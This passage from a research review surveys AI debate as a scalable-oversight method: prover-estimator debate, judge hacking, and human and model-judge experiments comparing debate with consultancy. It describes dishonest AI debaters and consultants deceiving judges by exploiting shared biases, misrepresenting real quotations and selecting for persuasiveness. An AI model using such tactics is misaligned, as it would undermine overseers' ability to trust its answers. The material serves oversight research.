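*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds to that problem. One agent, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to say which one is false. The prover then chooses the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a claim that is easy to check.

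In the example with 1,024 claims, the estimator can give every claim a probability of about 99.9%. A prover that does not know where the flaw is either cannot find a claim on which this estimate is badly wrong, so obfuscation does not help it. But here the truth of the conclusion depends on the small difference between 99.9% and 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability assumption, under which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot change the verdict on the main claim. As a result, the method guarantees nothing for a correct answer if a single error would invalidate its only supporting argument.

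The protocol also requires that the prover can break a true claim down, in a manageable number of steps, into claims the judge can check. The estimator has to respond as well as possible to the prover's strategy, which is again a condition on the equilibrium rather than on any particular stage of training.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an attempt to train models to play this game on QuALITY. The models were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than current leading models, and stronger models checked the final claims. The estimator was trained to give calibrated probabilities and the prover to earn a higher reward, but neither learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover's behavior had moved from the original model's stayed almost flat.

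A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows some of the problems. The subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the story. The models that checked the final claims were also inconsistent, so the rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

Guan and Hou argue that these failures are structural and not just a result of the models' small size. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they tried nothing larger than 8 billion parameters and the prover hardly changed during training. They also kept the debates shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments. They do not see the result as refuting the theory, but it does show that a proof about equilibrium does not guarantee that ordinary training will reach that equilibrium.

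### Judges with predictable errors

All these guarantees depend on the judge being right about the last claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal proofs about debate usually define the correct answer by human judgments. Sampling many raters reduces random error but does not help when most people make the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023.

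Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They consider a judge's average accuracy less important than its accuracy in the worst case, on the claims that an adversary can steer the debate toward.

A more skilled dishonest debater may lower judge accuracy even if the honest debater can refute every false claim. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of simple claims, and a dishonest debater can end the debate on any one of several. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is about 10% with 10 independent claims and 63% with 100. These figures are upper limits on the dishonest debater's chance of winning, because an honest opponent may be able to keep the debate from ending on some of the claims. But a more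 skilled dishonest debater can find more such claims and is better at recognizing the ones the judge will get wrong. Reinforcement learning experiments have since produced judge hacking in practice.

Voudouris and colleagues propose juries as a partial remedy. If each juror is independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three jurors is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of seven is right 87% of the time. But if a shared bias leaves each juror only 30% likely to be right about a particular claim, adding jurors makes the verdict less accurate, with a majority of three right 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13%. A jury therefore helps against a skilled liar only if its members make different mistakes, and a liar who can choose the topic will look for claims that the jurors tend to get wrong in the same way.

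For this reason Voudouris and colleagues favor diverse juries. They leave open how to weigh the jurors' confidence, how much diversity is enough, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether to combine people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues, who tested several kinds of panel, describe their evidence on these questions as preliminary.

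## Experiments with human debaters and human judges

The first tests of debate on ordinary text used human debaters, because people argued much better than the language models of the time. A skilled human debater can also stand in for a future AI system that argues better than current ones. These experiments take a lot of people's time, so most are small. The earliest ones found that debate did not help judges.

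### Debates of one and two turns

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue about stories from QuALITY. For each question, they wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned $0.50 each time a judge chose the wrong answer they had defended and $0.10 each time a judge chose the correct one, so they had good reason to make the wrong answers convincing.

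The 194 judges worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and, unlike the judges in a hidden-passage task, could search the story. They saw either the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments. About half the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both people who had skimmed the story and people who had read it. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

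So the quotations helped, but the arguments did not. Writers with opposite goals chose those quotations, however. The result is therefore evidence against the value of the surrounding prose, but much weaker evidence against letting opponents choose what the judge sees.

Judges also responded to features unrelated to correctness. Ten extra words made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer an argument supported, and an extra quotation made them 4.2 points more likely. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so a writer on either side could become more persuasive by writing more without making the judges more accurate.

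Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer answered the other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. The 16 judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain.

The judges still did no better when they read arguments. With the quotations but no arguments, they chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were correct 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another round, the bonuses were set so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers then fell to about 13%, with or without the arguments.

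Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Members of the team rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and both sides averaged more than 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they attacked. However, some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, so both writers could make a reasonable case.

Michael and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier studies, later suggested three reasons why these debates did not help. The debates ended after a single reply, so nobody had to defend that reply against criticism. Judges could not ask questions. A judge who can skim the story may also learn enough from it to pay little attention to the debaters. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but Khan and colleagues' human judges, who could not see the story, later reached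 88% accuracy after only three rounds. This suggests that hiding the story matters more than having longer debates.

### Debaters from a university team

Michael and colleagues changed all three conditions. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. In 91% of debates, judges started with little or no opinion, giving opening probabilities between 45% and 55%.

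Between February and August 2023, the team ran 413 sessions with human judges. The debaters and consultants were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

| Who argued, and how | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
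| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When people argued, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and they needed fewer rounds. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would score about 92.5%, because the debaters considered some of the official answers arguable or wrong.

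The score in the last column is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1, and only judges in the human debates did better than that. Judges in the other three settings were right at least 74% of the time but still scored below −1, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds and partly because of overconfidence. A judge who gives the wrong answer a probability of 95% scores about −4.3. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

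Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet their judges learned less. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claims, so the consultant has to rely on quotations. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

### What changed when people replaced GPT-4

GPT-4 debated worse than people did. It supplied about a third as much new quoted text per round, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it lower for the quality of its evidence and for how well it answered its opponent. Michael and colleagues therefore treat the change from GPT-4 to human debaters as an increase in skill. Judge accuracy with human debaters was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy than with GPT-4. This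 was the first evidence that greater skill has opposite effects on judge accuracy in the two protocols.

Judges accepted the answer of a dishonest GPT-4 consultant 13% of the time and that of a dishonest human consultant 40% of the time. For honest consultants, the rate was 74% with GPT-4 and about 88% with humans, the latter worked out from the overall accuracy. Human consultants were thus more persuasive whether they were right or wrong, but accuracy fell because they gained about 27 points when wrong and only about 14 when right. The ceiling on consultancy did not cause the drop, since accuracy could have been as high as 86% at the human consultants' average win rate of about 64%.

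Dishonest consultants have to keep giving plausible evidence for a false claim while the judge asks questions. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, so evasive replies count against that answer. This may help explain why dishonest consultants succeed 40% of the time, when a judge who guessed would be wrong half the time.

Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 was a lying consultant (87%) than when it was an honest one (74%). Judges who caught it in a clumsy lie could be sure of the answer, but an honest consultant never gave them that certainty. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest made it a weak liar. If so, the comparison between GPT-4 and people reflects willingness to deceive as well as skill at arguing.

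### Why judges made mistakes

Michael and colleagues also labeled the causes of error in every human session that ended in a wrong verdict (24 debates and 25 consultancies), sometimes giving one session several labels. In 13 of the consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 11 of the debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. The team expects better consultants to hide evidence more effectively and better honest debaters to overlook less of it, which would widen the gap between the protocols.

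Some of the judges' mistakes would be easy to prevent. In 8 of the 24 debates, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Requiring one more round would let them respond.

Judges could make other mistakes more often as debaters improve. In 7 of the 24 debates, the dishonest debater exploited a judge's mistaken intuition, and a more skilled debater could presumably do this more often. Michael and colleagues recognize that dishonest debaters would improve too.

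The labels also cover only the sessions in which the judge was wrong. If a dishonest debater missed an argument that would have won, the judge probably gave the correct verdict, so the session was not labeled. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 84% accuracy may come from such misses. Counting them would require inventing better dishonest arguments and guessing whether the judge would have believed them.

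The team also did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debates were about stories, and a short quotation could often settle the question, whereas Barnes and Christiano had chosen physics problems partly to find the limits of debate. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether obfuscated arguments would be a problem on technical questions.

### How strong the evidence is

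Each human debate took about two hours of people's time in total, so the samples are small. The difference between 84% and 74% is barely significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.04), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 21 points. Critics also objected that the team did not adjust for making several comparisons.

The evidence about skill is weaker. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points with human debaters and −2 points with GPT-4. This 12-point change has a margin of error of about 16 points, so chance could explain it. Neither of the six-point changes is significant alone. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these calculations treat the sessions as independent, although the same people judged many of them and the team often used several questions about one story.

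The settings also differed in other ways. The team added consultancy in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, and the participants changed over time. Judges varied a good deal in ability. The two best, both members of the research team, were right in all 36 human debates they judged, which means the other judges were right in about 80% of theirs. Michael and colleagues checked their main results with partial controls for such differences, but results from two levels of debater skill can at most suggest a trend.

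### Judges who start with beliefs

On a public controversy, unlike the plot of an unfamiliar science fiction story, a judge may already believe the wrong answer, and a persuasive debater can take advantage of that. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people in the United States with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. These judges assessed claims such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite both reliable sources and misinformation that the researchers had collected, and the judges could not open the sources.

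Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the arguments to 70.1% after them. Across 448 consultancies, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the conference version, which also reports human judgments of climate claims, Rahman and colleagues found that judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the two topics. On COVID-19 claims, the advantage was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views and 5 points for skeptics, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

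The way the team chose judges makes the 10-point gap on COVID-19 claims harder to interpret. They ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges to continue to the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, the judges had also practiced the task. Both groups had similar accuracy before reading any arguments, which reduces the concern. But more thoughtful judges may learn more from the arguments they read, so part of the gap may be due to the judges rather than the protocol.

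Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having each participant judge only one session. Their 507 participants considered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One was supersonic passenger aircraft. US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for them, but someone who thinks they never existed is likely to believe that the policy funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two accounts in three turns of up to 100 words. They wrote simultaneously, because earlier work by Carro on debaters' own beliefs had found that judges tended to favor whoever spoke second. The judges had no hidden passage to ask about, but they knew less about the subject than the debaters.

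Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 people) after debates. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change of two people out of 80. The gain from debate is significant, but the group began below 50%, so a debate that left everyone unsure would also have raised accuracy, to about 50%. The final figure is 7.6 points above guessing, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate weakened mistaken beliefs than that it led people to the truth.

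Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same general topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the confidence interval for the final figure (49% to 67%) also includes chance. After debates, including those followed by group discussion, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

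Neither study varied how persuasive the debaters were. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5. The gain was larger in the study with the stronger model, but the questions, the participants and their starting accuracy also differed, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of debater skill. Both studies suggest that debate can help people who start out wrong, but they don't show whether it would help them more or less if the debaters argued better.

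Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing persuasiveness when they used language models as judges. They gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and beliefs of the human participants, and in some debates they also gave this information to the debaters so that they could adapt their arguments. Judge accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters had this information and 77.3% when they did not. Adapting the arguments therefore made little difference, but the honest and dishonest debaters had the same information. A consultant arguing without an opponent, or a dishonest debater with more information than its opponent, might have made more use of it.

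### Weaker models and panels as judges

Carro and colleagues also had eight models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 judge their debates, and most did not become more accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, the only significant gain among models judging without any assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, while Gemma 3, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models started with accuracies between 85% and 93%, so debates could add little. They are therefore poor substitutes for a judge who needs the debaters' knowledge. The three small models had more room to improve, but all became less accurate.

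The researchers then instructed models to start with a correct or incorrect belief about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward whichever belief it was assigned. After debates, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the assigned belief was correct, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was incorrect. Other models were easier to correct. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the incorrect belief.

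Panels of judges also gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of human participants by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. These figures come from a reanalysis of the individual judgments, not a separate experiment. Discussing the debate afterward did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussions and 62.2% after them.

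Discussion could make panels of models less accurate. The researchers assembled panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some a correct belief and others an incorrect one, and had them discuss each debate for three rounds. Judges who held the minority view often gave in to the majority. In panels of three, those with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer adopted the correct one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. When a panel of three had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

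The wrong answer gained support even though minority judges with the correct answer were more confident than those with the wrong one. Carro and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Incorrect positions may be more persuasive, which would challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alternatively, the models may have adhered more strongly to the instruction to hold an incorrect belief, in which case the setup partly caused the drift. The judges in these discussions were also persuading one another, without the training to win or the opposing incentives that debaters would have.

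Panels that mixed different models and demographic descriptions showed the opposite pattern. In diverse panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of three, the reversal was small enough to be due to chance. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy for either uniform or diverse panels. These results fit the argument of Voudouris and colleagues that juries help only when their members make different mistakes. However, the diverse panels also started with more accurate judges, and the experiment did not separate the effects of model and demographic diversity.

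## Selecting language models for persuasiveness: the 2024 reading-comprehension study

Michael and colleagues could compare only two levels of debating skill, GPT-4 and people. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters out of language models, rated their persuasiveness without an answer key, and measured how accurate a judge was with each. They found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

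### Questions with clear answers

For the hidden-passage task, Khan and colleagues chose science fiction stories, most from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that the judges would be unlikely to know them. They kept a question only if every QuALITY annotator with unlimited time answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the annotators limited to 45 seconds got it right. The answers are therefore clear to a careful reader but hard to find by skimming.

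This filter favors the honest debater. It removed most debatable questions of the kind Parrish and colleagues had included, so the results apply to disputes where the evidence clearly supports one side.

The tool that verifies quotations ignores capital letters and punctuation. It checks that the words appear in the story, but not who says them or when, so a debater can still mislead the judge with a real quotation.

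At first the model judge ignored the tool's labels. Khan and colleagues edited debate transcripts on 150 questions, either relabeling one debater's verified quotations as unverified or removing the labels, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. After they rewrote the judge's instructions to stress verification, its accuracy was high when the wrong debater's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the correct debater's were. The judge thus resisted invented evidence because of its instructions, and even with the new ones it sometimes believed unverified quotations.

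### Building 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues made the tournament debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly by using best-of-N sampling as they wrote their arguments. The debater writes N versions of an argument. For each version, a scoring model that, like the judge, cannot see the story reads the debate so far, the new argument, and a placeholder reply in which the opponent only insists on being right. It then gives a probability that the debater's answer is correct, and the version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

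In one example from the study, a debater argues that a story's narrator does not consider a man who poses as an alien to be a hero. The scoring model gave one version a probability of 99.98% and another 95%, so the debater used the first. GPT-4-Turbo was both the scoring model and the main judge, so this procedure optimizes arguments directly for the judge's preferences. Valentine, a co-author of the study, considers the procedure a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning.

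The other method was critique-and-refinement. A critic model that could read the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of an argument, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the argument in response. Some debaters combined the two methods.

The tournament included seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. In each match, two debaters argued both sides of 291 questions. These are some of the results with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

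| Debater | Opponent | Debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 81.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one argument | 77.4% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 | Claude 2.1, one argument | 59.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one argument | Claude 2.1, one argument | 58.2% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 55.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 | 53.4% |
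| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 8 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | 50.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | GPT-4-Turbo, one argument | 50.4% |

Persuasiveness varied more with the underlying language model than with the optimization method. Best-of-N sampling helped the weakest model most, and critique-and-refinement helped less than best-of-N. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder for models than recognizing a good argument.

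The researchers report that GPT-4-Turbo's skill leveled off beyond best-of-16. They suspect the higher randomness setting they used for best-of-32 made the arguments too varied. But best-of-8 and best-of-16 used the same setting as each other, and the match between them was also almost even, so diminishing returns probably explain part of the plateau.

The study covers a limited range of debater skill. Averaged over three model judges, the best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and the best-of-16 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rating of −60, which implies that the stronger debater would win 76% of the time. Valentine expects that training the debaters would produce a wider spread.

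### How accurate the judges were

For the comparison of protocols, Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo for both debaters and for the consultant.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (the dataset's annotators) |

The team recruited 30 people as judges, paid them $35 an hour, and trained them for a week on easier questions. They kept 21 after a further test. They chose judges by how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts, to avoid using the answer key for the hard questions. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Half the protocols let judges question the debaters or the consultant, while in the other half they only read a finished transcript.

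Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read (*p* = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (*p* = 0.048). The 953 verdicts cover only 47 questions, so they carry less information than verdicts on 953 separate questions would. Judges were no more accurate after debates in which they could ask questions than after debates they only read. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since judges can use questions to steer the debaters toward whatever is still unclear.

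The team also compared the protocols on 400 questions using only model judges. Every judge they tried was more accurate after debates than after consultancies. A more capable judge model raised accuracy after debates but hardly changed it after consultancies. According to Valentine, debate gave the GPT-4-Turbo judge a large gain over the baselines, the Claude 2.1 judge a slight gain, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge no clear benefit.

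Having GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and taking the majority verdict also raised its accuracy by about four percentage points. In consultancy, the same procedure lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Majority voting reduces random mistakes, so in consultancy the judge probably believed the same wrong consultants each time.

When the judges were people, pooling up to six verdicts on a question and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate on the question, so pooling also averaged out differences in how well the debaters had argued. Khan and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from correcting judges' mistakes and how much from correcting debaters'.

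Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran the published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no best-of-N sampling. The judge was right 40% of the time alone and 82.5% after debates. It was right 97.5% of the time when a consultant argued for the correct answer and 32.5% when the consultant argued for the wrong one. It did better with the correct consultant than when it read the story itself (85%). The two consultant figures average 65%, although Fleming's table gives 57.5%.

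The debate result is higher than the 76% that Khan and colleagues measured with more persuasive debaters. But the rerun used 40 questions, so its margin of error is about 12 points. It supports the comparison between protocols but doesn't help settle whether persuasiveness raises accuracy.

### Accuracy and persuasiveness

In the tournament, debaters were generally more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

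Next, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. Khan and colleagues call this weak evidence that debate would produce truthful answers if the debaters played optimally.

GPT-4-Turbo both scored the debaters' arguments and judged the debates, so the debaters might merely have learned that model's preferences. To test this, the team had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not helped choose the arguments, judge the same debates. Accuracy again rose with the debaters' ratings, so the gains do not come only from quirks of GPT-4-Turbo. All three judges could still share some weaknesses.

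When Khan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions, accuracy was lower and the link between skill and accuracy was weaker. They attribute this to the two models' different preferences. GPT-4-Base may also have been a poor scorer, because it strongly favored whichever answer came first.

A more serious problem is that much of the variation in skill comes from differences between language models. GPT-4-Turbo may both argue and read stories better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and better reading could help the honest debater most. In a separate plot of only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rose with win rate. That makes it more likely that persuasiveness itself plays a part, but its effect is hard to measure with only two models and a plateau near best-of-16.

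Consultancy showed the opposite trend, with judge accuracy falling as N increased and wrong consultants gaining more than correct ones. Some of this decline comes from the arithmetic ceiling on consultancy, but GPT-4-Turbo's 54% accuracy with the best-of-16 consultant is barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The scoring model's probabilities varied much more between versions of an argument for a wrong answer than between versions of an argument for a correct one, which may explain why wrong consultants gained more. Arguments for correct answers often scored close to 100% already, so choosing the best of 16 could add little, while the wrong side could discard many poor attempts. Wrong debaters benefit from this selection too, but the correct side's advantage in debate still grew, which suggests that an opponent's replies undid much of the benefit.

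Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar trend on the same kind of task by changing only the debaters' instructions. They began with 35 sets of instructions in seven families, such as rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. Over 20 generations, they repeatedly dropped the lower-rated half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ratings and judge accuracy correlated at 0.89.

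The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment used only 10 questions and the researchers deliberately bred one family of strategies to argue badly. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between competent and incompetent debaters. Strategies based on rational argument led for most of the run, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two generations. The experiment ended there, so it is unclear whether accuracy would have kept rising with deceptive strategies in the lead.

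### When only the dishonest debater is strong

Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy in matches between copies of the same debater, but their published win rates also say something about unequal matches. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when the weaker debater has the correct answer, and *b* its accuracy when the stronger debater does. The weaker debater wins in the first case when the judge is right and in the second when the judge is wrong, so its average win rate is

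(*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

In the match between GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 8) and GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32), the weaker debater's win rate was 18.1%, so *a* = *b* − 0.638. Since *b* cannot be more than 1, *a* cannot be more than 0.362. The judge was therefore right at most 36.2% of the time when the stronger model defended the wrong answer, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

When Claude 2.1 judged the same debates, the weaker debater won 25.3% of the time, which gives an upper limit of 51%. The better judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was therefore not clearly safer here. It distinguishes more sharply between good and bad arguments, which helps the honest side only if its arguments are good enough.

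GPT-3.5-Turbo is a weak opponent that often invents or repeats quotations, so these matches show what happens when the honest debater argues badly. They don't test how well a skilled dishonest debater does against a competent opponent, but they confirm that the gain in accuracy depends on both debaters improving together.

### Whether people showed the same trend

The main human study used one strong debater, so it cannot show whether people become more accurate as persuasiveness rises. Khan and colleagues ran other relevant experiments with the same judges.

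Between early November and mid-December 2023, the researchers tested several versions of GPT-4 as debaters while refining their methods. The first version used no optimization, and later ones used best-of-4 sampling, critiques or both. Human judges who only read the debates were 86% to 92% accurate across these experiments, and 88% accurate in the main study, which used best-of-16 sampling. Their accuracy did not clearly improve as the debaters became more persuasive, although each experiment used different questions, which could hide a small improvement.

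In January 2024, the team tested two debaters that model judges had rated much lower: Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 sampling, rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling, rated −60. Across 519 judgments on 32 questions, people were less accurate after these debates than after any with GPT-4 models. Both models were also less persuasive as consultants.

People were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though those debaters' ratings were more than twice as far apart as those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, which differed by 62 points. If accuracy rose steadily with rating, the larger gap should have produced the larger difference in accuracy.

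The human data therefore show a step up from weaker models to GPT-4, not a gradual trend. Debate still beats consultancy with human judges, but the evidence that accuracy rises with persuasiveness comes almost entirely from model judges. Those judges saw only one kind of task, and Valentine has said that the trend "was only tested in QuALITY."

### Why quotations matter

To find out what the judge was learning from, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in which the experts could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and the experts used best-of-16 sampling.

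Judges were less accurate in both protocols without quotations, because an expert with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They were much more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments. Any argument helped the wrong side, because a debater could use it to misrepresent what a genuine quotation meant. Parrish and colleagues had found a weaker version of this pattern with human judges.

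More persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, even if prose helps the wrong side, probably because persuasiveness in this task consists largely of quoting well. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often invented quotations or repeated old ones. Judges were told to reward verified quotations, so a debater could win more often by finding better evidence, and the story contains better evidence for the correct answer.

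Of 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they too mostly used quotations to decide. Khan and colleagues nevertheless kept the debaters' prose in their main experiments because it is easier for people to follow and closer to how people use language models.

"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" also acknowledges that debate needs evidence the judge can verify. Without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the real one could not tell. It predicts that debates in other fields would need their own checks, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. Some of what a strong model knows may have no source it could quote. The model would then have to persuade through its prose, and in this experiment persuasive prose mostly helped the debater with the wrong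 answer.

### Longer arguments and more rounds

The GPT-4-Turbo judge preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse, which made some early results hard to interpret. Critique-and-refinement seemed to make debaters more persuasive, but the revised arguments were often much longer, and the researchers could not tell whether they were any better. They could not have detected the problem from win rates alone, because a longer argument wins more often whichever answer it defends. They therefore asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150 words.

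More rounds did not make debates more informative. In debates of up to six rounds with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was about equally accurate throughout, but a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became much less accurate after the second round. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in the main experiments so that each debater could criticize its opponent and then answer criticism of its own argument.

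This is consistent with the theory of debate, in which extra rounds narrow the dispute until the judge has to check only one small claim. In this study, the judge reads the whole transcript, so every round adds material to weigh, and a weak judge can lose track of it. Each round also gives the debater defending the wrong answer another chance to explain away the evidence.

The scoring model gave arguments for the wrong answer lower probabilities in later rounds, but this may not contradict the previous result. In the first round, the model compared each argument only with the placeholder reply, while from the second round on it had also seen a real argument from the other side. The decline may therefore reflect only the benefit of seeing an opposing argument, which the judge already sees after one round.

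Later work suggests that the effect of extra rounds depends on the setting. In a 2026 training experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning. This judge made better judgments when the first debater could reply to its critic. Allowing the reply also led to more capital letters, bold text and accusations against the critic.

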